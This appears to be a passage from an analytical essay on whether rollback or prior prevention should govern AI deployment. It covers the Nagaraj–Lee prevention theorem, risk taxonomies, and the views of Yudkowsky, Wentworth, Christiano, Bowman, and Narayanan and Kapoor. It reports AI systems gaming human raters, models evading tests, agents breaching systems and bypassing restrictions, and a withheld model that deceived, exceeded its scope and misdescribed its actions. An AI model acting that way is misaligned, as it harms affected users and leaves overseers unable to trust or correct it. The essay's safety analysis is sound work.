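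Suppose an AI-written query in a medical app lets an attacker change a patient's dosage, and the patient is injured. The patient could probably claim compensation from the app's maker, but it is less clear whether the developer of the coding assistant would also have to pay. Compensation doesn't fix the query, so other patients could be injured the same way until somebody rewrites it.

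## When must harm be prevented before release?

Some irreparable harm happens too quickly for a rollback to stop. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, set out to prove that a company facing such harm must make it impossible in advance. Both work for the US Federal Reserve system but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

### A theorem about prevention

Suppose an AI agent handles a company's money. Ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong refund, cause losses that the company can limit or recover. A catastrophic action, such as an irreversible transfer to a stranger's account, causes a permanent loss of at least θ.

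The company has three kinds of control. Review checks the agent's actions and blocks harmful ones. Reversibility makes actions easier to undo and limits how much one mistake can affect. Prevention removes the agent's ability to take catastrophic actions, for instance by withholding a permission.

The company also sets a limit B on its average loss in the worst 1% of the agent's runs. Let p be the probability that a run ends in catastrophe, under the worst attack the company is planning for. The theorem is that without prevention, the average loss in the worst 1% of runs is at least

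θ × min(1, p/0.01)

no matter how much the company spends on review and reversibility. If this is more than B, the company has to use prevention.

The proof starts from the best case, in which review and reversibility reduce ordinary losses to zero. The catastrophic losses remain because, in the model, neither control affects them. If p is below 1%, all the catastrophic runs are among the worst 1% of runs and make up a fraction p/0.01 of them. Each causes a loss of at least θ, so the average loss among the worst 1% is at least θp/0.01. If p is 1% or more, all of the worst 1% are catastrophic, and their average loss is at least θ.

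In the paper's example, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.59% and the limit B is $2,500. The formula gives about $29,700, nearly 12 times the limit. A simulation gives about $148,000, because many of the simulated catastrophes cost far more than $50,000. Nagaraj and Lee chose all these numbers for illustration, so they don't measure how dangerous any real agent is.

### The assumption behind it

The result depends almost entirely on the paper's assumption A3, that only prevention reduces catastrophic losses, so review can't intercept the irreversible action. This assumption nearly implies the conclusion. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge the dependence, writing that if review blocks a catastrophic action with probability q, the lower bound is multiplied by 1 − q, and that the theorem is not "a universal law".

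In the example, review that blocked 90% of catastrophic actions would reduce the simulated catastrophic loss from $148,000 to $14,800, which is still above the limit. Review would have to block about 98.3% to meet the limit by itself. Blocking 90% would still help, because prevention would then have to remove only 83% of the remaining catastrophic loss instead of 98% of the original. These figures assume that ordinary losses are zero. An earlier simulation in the same paper lets review block catastrophic actions, so A3 fails in at least one of the paper's own examples.

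Whether A3 is true of a real agent depends mostly on when the review happens. A reviewer can stop a transfer that needs their approval before it leaves, but not one they read about in the log the next day. Nagaraj and Lee count a separate authorisation step for irreversible actions as prevention, so the theorem is less restrictive in practice than it seems: an agent may still propose a transfer, as long as it can't complete it alone.

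A delay can also make A3 false. Railway, the host that recovered PocketOS's database, waits 48 hours before it deletes data for good, so a deletion can be reversed during that time. If a company takes one day on average to notice wrongful deletions, and is equally likely to notice one in any given hour, it will notice about 86% of them in time.

One of the paper's arguments for prevention doesn't depend on A3. A control that rarely fails is still not enough if the loss is very large and the agent runs very often. In the earlier simulation, review alone reduced the probability of an unblocked catastrophe to about 0.066% per run, so an agent that does a million runs a year would still cause about 660 catastrophes a year.

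The theorem is also about the losses in a typical set of runs, not the number of runs. Suppose the agent does 1,000 runs a day and 0.59% of them end in catastrophe, which is about six a day. A rollback after one day instead of four prevents about 18 catastrophes, although it can't help the first six victims. A fast rollback can therefore still reduce irreversible harm, but the theorem shows that a company can't rely on one to keep the harm from each run within a strict limit.

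Prevention may also last longer than detection. A filter that recognises today's attacks has to improve as attackers do, whereas denying an agent permission to transfer money still works against more skilled attackers. However, a more capable model may find a way around a restriction, as OpenAI's model did when it posted its results on GitHub.

### When a disaster strikes and how long its damage lasts

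How much a rollback can help with a disaster also depends on when the disaster is likely to happen. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains a distinction it credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a certain situation and grows with the time spent in it. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. The entry suggests AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

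An agent with a constant daily chance of deleting a database poses a state risk, and rolling the agent back ends that risk. If the agent instead deletes the database the first time somebody asks it to free up disk space, the risk is closer to a step risk, because nearly all the danger comes in the first few minutes.

The distinction between state and step risks resembles the one between stock and flow harms, but it concerns when a disaster may strike rather than how long the damage lasts. An asteroid strike is a state risk, yet its damage could be permanent. A new model can crash a customer's software on the first morning because it formats its replies differently from the old one. That is a step risk, but the harm mostly ends when the old model returns.

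| | Harm ends with withdrawal | Harm lasts |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk grows with time in use** | Each day brings another chance of an outage | Each day brings another chance that an agent deletes a database |
| **Risk comes with the change** | The new reply format crashes customers' programs | The agent publishes private records during its first task |

Preventing harm before release matters most when a faster rollback wouldn't help and repair would help little. For other harms that are hard to repair, a faster rollback makes the loss less likely but no smaller.

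Waiting can carry a state risk of its own. If a new model would find security flaws that attackers might exploit any day, delaying its release leaves those flaws open for longer. Delay helps with a step risk only if the developer uses the time, for example to test the model or protect the systems it will use.

### Failures that allow no second try

The most serious failure would be one that left nobody able to correct anything. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that people building artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, have to expect failures like this. His first example is Viking 1, a spacecraft that NASA landed on Mars in the 1970s. Since nobody could go to Mars to fix it, its engineers had designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, NASA sent an update meant to protect the ageing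 battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

Withdrawing an AI model similarly depends on things like control of the servers and a saved copy of an earlier model. If a fault leaves these intact, the developer can still respond, even if the fault does a lot of damage. PocketOS had a small version of the Viking problem when one command deleted both its live database and the backups needed to restore it.

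Yudkowsky's second example is about how lessons from earlier missions and ground tests can fail to carry over. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked into the feed lines during 11 months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth exactly reproduced those 11 months.

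He also answers the objection that developers will get many tries because they will release many models. Being able to retry parts of a project doesn't mean being able to retry the whole project. A shoe company can make many bad shoes before a good one, but it can go bankrupt only once. France could lose many skirmishes with Germany in 1940, but once it had lost the war, it couldn't go back to 1929 and extend its fortifications.

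The two spacecraft losses illustrate the possibility well, but they are poor evidence of how likely it is, since Yudkowsky picked them because they ended badly. NASA also survived both losses and could learn from them. An AI failure would rule out a second try only if it removed the people who could learn from it, or their power to act. How likely that is depends on the capabilities and goals of future systems, which we can't infer from spacecraft.

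### When trial and error fails

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth describes problems that escape correction because developers don't see them, even though they could fix them. His simplest example is a software manager who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. The programmers soon write software that fails silently, so the manager sees fewer errors while customers have as many problems as before.

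Wentworth thinks that training AI on human ratings has the same effect. In one case, a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball so that the human judge would think it was grasping the ball. The training rewards whatever looks good, so the faults that remain are disproportionately the ones people overlook. The flattering GPT-4o update fits this quite well, because users in the trial liked the fault.

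In other cases, nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator. It works perfectly and spreads all over the world, but nobody thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real example of feedback that came too slowly. It made engines run more smoothly, but its harm took decades of large-scale use to appear, so a laboratory test could not reveal it.

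Leaded petrol is also the hardest case for a staged release. A company could have sold it to 1% of drivers for a year, found no problem, and then sold it to everyone. When a product might cause a stock harm like this, one would expect no early complaints whether or not it is safe.

Wentworth concludes that if trial and error works for AI, humanity will probably survive anyway, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it fails. A commenter on the post objects that trial and error can work to different degrees, and a technique that catches some faults may decide the outcome. Wentworth replies that companies will fix the visible faults anyway, since their customers complain about them. He thinks trial and error is almost certain to fail for aligning human-level AI. The commenter seems right that the examples don't justify so much confidence, because they show several ways a developer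 can miss a fault, but not how often developers will miss the faults that matter.

### Learning from failures that people survive

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, takes a position in between. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 response to Yudkowsky, he accepted that developers may have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he argued, against Yudkowsky, that before then they can learn which methods work from experiments and survivable failures.

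The total risk from a series of releases depends largely on whether those lessons reduce the risk faster than new capabilities increase it. Suppose a developer releases 50 models, and the first has a 1% chance of causing a failure that allows no second try. If the risk stays at 1% for each model, the chance of at least one such failure is about 40%. If lessons from each release halve the risk of the next, the chance is about 2%. If growing capabilities instead multiply the risk by 1.05 with each release, it is about 88%. These rates are invented, but they show why two people can agree about the risk of the next model and still disagree about the risk of the whole series.

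Sam Bowman makes a more practical case for learning from mistakes in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*. He compares alignment to bowling with bumpers, which keep a beginner's badly aimed ball out of the gutter. The developer trains a model and examines it with many largely independent methods, such as testing its behaviour and looking for warning signs in its internal workings. If one method finds a problem, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training, and tries again. After release, the developer monitors the model and has further chances to catch problems.

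This is also rollback, but most of it happens before public release, when withdrawing a model leaves less harm behind. The plan depends on Bowman's assumption that if a model is misaligned enough to do unrecoverable harm, some known method could detect the misalignment first.

Whether safeguards fail independently matters as much as how many there are. If each of six safeguards misses 30% of dangerous models, and they fail independently, all six miss a dangerous model only about once in 1,400 cases. But if 5% of dangerous models can evade all six for the same reason, perhaps because they recognise when they are being tested, the combined safeguards miss more than one in 20, and adding a seventh with the same weakness hardly helps.

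Repeated retraining can also make a passing test result less trustworthy. Bowman warns that a developer who retrains a model until it passes may select one that evades detection. Suppose the tests pass 90% of sound models and 1% of dangerous ones. If half of all training attempts produce a dangerous model, only about 1% of the models that pass are dangerous. If 99% of attempts do, more than half of the models that pass are dangerous, even though the tests are just as accurate. A developer who needed 50 attempts should therefore trust the result much less than one who needed two.

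Bowman expects his assumptions to start failing once models are much better than people at reasoning. His plan is for systems roughly as capable as human experts, which he hopes can help with safety research on stronger ones. So he and Yudkowsky disagree less about superintelligence than about whether people will get enough usable lessons and help before it arrives.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less emphasis on the model and argue for resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and they want many separate defences outside the model. For example, a bank that can withstand human hackers is also better protected against attacks by AI. Unlike a test before release, such a defence doesn't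 require anyone to foresee which model will attack.

Resilience works best when failures don't all happen at once. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 256 agents that each ran into trouble independently, and found that a company had to plan for a bad loss of about $153 per agent. The figure rose to $782 when all 256 used the same underlying model, because a single fault could affect them all. These numbers are again illustrative, but customers of a popular model do share its faults. A city can help one hospital whose records an agent has deleted much more easily than all its hospitals in the same week.

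| | Will someone notice in time? | Can people recover? | Do lessons carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Often not, because training hides faults or harm appears slowly | Perhaps not, if the harm has spread before anyone sees it | Only for faults that people can see |
| Yudkowsky | Perhaps, but too late to act | Not from the worst failures | Not reliably, because each new system is different |
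| Christiano | Often, in experiments and weaker models | From earlier failures, though perhaps not from a critical one | Enough to be very useful |
| Bowman | Probably, if there are many good safeguards | Yes, if a safeguard works first | Yes, up to roughly human-level systems |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Usually, because AI spreads slowly | Usually, if society prepares | Yes, as with other technologies |

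Nobody in this debate thinks a rollback can undo an irreversible loss. They disagree mainly about whether warning signs will come before such a loss and whether developers will understand them. The failures described so far support both sides. Monitored use by a few staff revealed problems in OpenAI's long-running model that the company's tests had missed. But OpenAI may have taken weeks to notice the Medicare breach, even though, as far as anyone has reported, the agent wasn't trying to hide from the company.

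### Sorting failures by persistence

A developer can decide what to release without settling this dispute. For each failure it can foresee, it can ask what harm would remain if it withdrew the model after a realistic period of use, how quickly that harm would fade, and who could repair it. It can then take more care over the failures whose harm would last longest.

| Foreseeable failure | What remains after withdrawal | What the developer could require |
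|---|---|---|
| Rude or slow replies | Very little | A staged release and a fast rollback |
| Insecure code | Flaws that may last for years | Security tests before release, and records that let customers find the code |
| Wrongful benefit decisions | Debts and false records until someone corrects them | A person who makes the final decision, and a working appeals process |
| Deleting a customer's only copy of its data | Possibly a permanent loss | No permission to delete without approval or a delay |
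| A dangerous flaw in a model with public weights | Every downloaded copy | Testing the flaw on a hosted version first |

The fourth row suggests that a developer can often compromise by releasing a model but withholding the actions that can't be undone. For instance, an agent can find files that look unnecessary, while a person decides whether to delete them. Classes of reversibility like those of Waghmare and Sufi can help developers decide which actions to withhold. But irreversibility alone is a bad reason to withhold an action, because most mistaken emails do little harm even though nobody can unsend them.

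The size of the loss matters as well. Suppose letting an agent send emails alone saves one unit of work each time, and one email in 1,000 contains a mistake that loses 100 units. The average loss is 0.1 units per email, less than the work saved, so the agent should be allowed to send them alone. Suppose letting it delete backups alone also saves one unit, but one deletion in 10,000 loses a million units. The average loss is then 100 units per deletion, so a person should approve each one, even though these mistakes are ten times rarer than the email mistakes.

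OpenAI split a model's abilities in a similar way when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), this was the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity. The company thought it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests, gave a limited set of organisations access first, and kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Stolen data can't be made private again, so it makes sense to restrict that ability more tightly than the rest of the model, though this only works if the restrictions hold.

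### Failures that nobody has foreseen

Developers can't classify a harm as stock or flow if they haven't thought of it. Before the speedrun, OpenAI's staff could have listed deleted files and leaked passwords as possible harms, but they might not have listed a useful training method appearing in public and then in competitors' record attempts. The people who first put lead in petrol would have had even more trouble estimating the half-life of damage they hadn't recognised.

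A developer can still identify and protect what it would need to recover from an unknown failure: backups, logs, a saved earlier model, and a way to switch off the current one. An agent should not be able to change any of these. With these protections, PocketOS would have lost its live database but kept its backups, whatever the reason for the deletion. To recover, Viking 1 would have needed a copy of its antenna software that an update could not overwrite.

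Backups and an off switch protect the ability to respond, but they don't prevent unknown harms. Backups can't make a leaked secret private again, and an off switch doesn't help with a harm that takes 20 years to appear. With harms like these, a developer can only limit how many people and systems a new model reaches while little is known about it, even though a small release takes longer to reveal rare faults.

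### Rules for harm that is hard to reverse

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) lists being difficult or impossible to reverse as one of the characteristics that can contribute to a risk being "systemic". Others include how fast the harm happens and whether it sets off further harm. Companies that sign the code agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks to be acceptable. This gives them a reason to examine lasting harm before release, but the code doesn't set a stricter limit for irreversible harm, and the developer makes the first judgment about what is acceptable.

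The proposed Systemic Irreversibility Baseline would give irreversibility a larger role. It has three tests:

- no intervention can return the affected people or institutions to something equivalent to their earlier state;
- the harm damages trust or reputation across many decisions and settings;
- the harm spreads faster than a central authority can correct it.

If a harm meets all three criteria, regulators would require developers to design against it in advance. Irreversible harm that stays local would fall under strict liability, where the developer pays even if it was careful. Repairable harm would stay under ordinary product-safety rules.

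This has the advantage of addressing persistence directly. But a death, or a childhood spent apart from one's parents, might count as local, and the law would then only require somebody to pay after it happened. It would be more sensible to require prevention when an irreversible harm is severe, even if it affects few people. The third test is also hard to apply before release, when nobody knows how far or how fast the harm will spread.

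### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions.

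*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately described its actions.

These two faults are especially bad together. An agent that exceeds its scope is more likely to do something irreversible, such as opening a system its user never meant it to touch. If it also misreports its actions, detection is delayed and repair is harder, because the owner of the affected system doesn't know what to look for. In the earlier formulas, the first fault raises λ, the rate of such events, and the second raises T, the exposure time.

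OpenAI had recent experience of such harm. Kobie (2026) recounts in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the company's agents had already breached several websites, including that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. But the public statements about GPT-6.1 Astra don't mention persistence as a criterion. OpenAI apparently compared the model's behaviour with its predecessor's without estimating how long any damage would last.

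GPT-6 Astra was a fairly demanding standard for its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have been worse than GPT-6 Astra and still no worse than models OpenAI had released before. Requiring each model to be at least as safe as the last is a useful rule, but it doesn't establish whether the current model is safe enough.

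The decision also had a drawback, because people had expected the new model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Jain described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. An agent that persists when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but it can also bypass a restriction.

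When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, customers still had GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the difference between the two models. A hospital with no substitute would lose more if its first medical AI were held back. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October and withdrawn it a week later, customers would also have had repairs to make and new routines to abandon.

We can't know how much harm the decision prevented, because nobody outside OpenAI used the model. The case supports Bowman's view that tests can catch a misaligned model before release, but we can't learn from it what the same tests miss.

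A model withheld from the public can still cause harm. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". Before an agent with internet access is first run internally, its developers have to decide which irreversible actions to allow.
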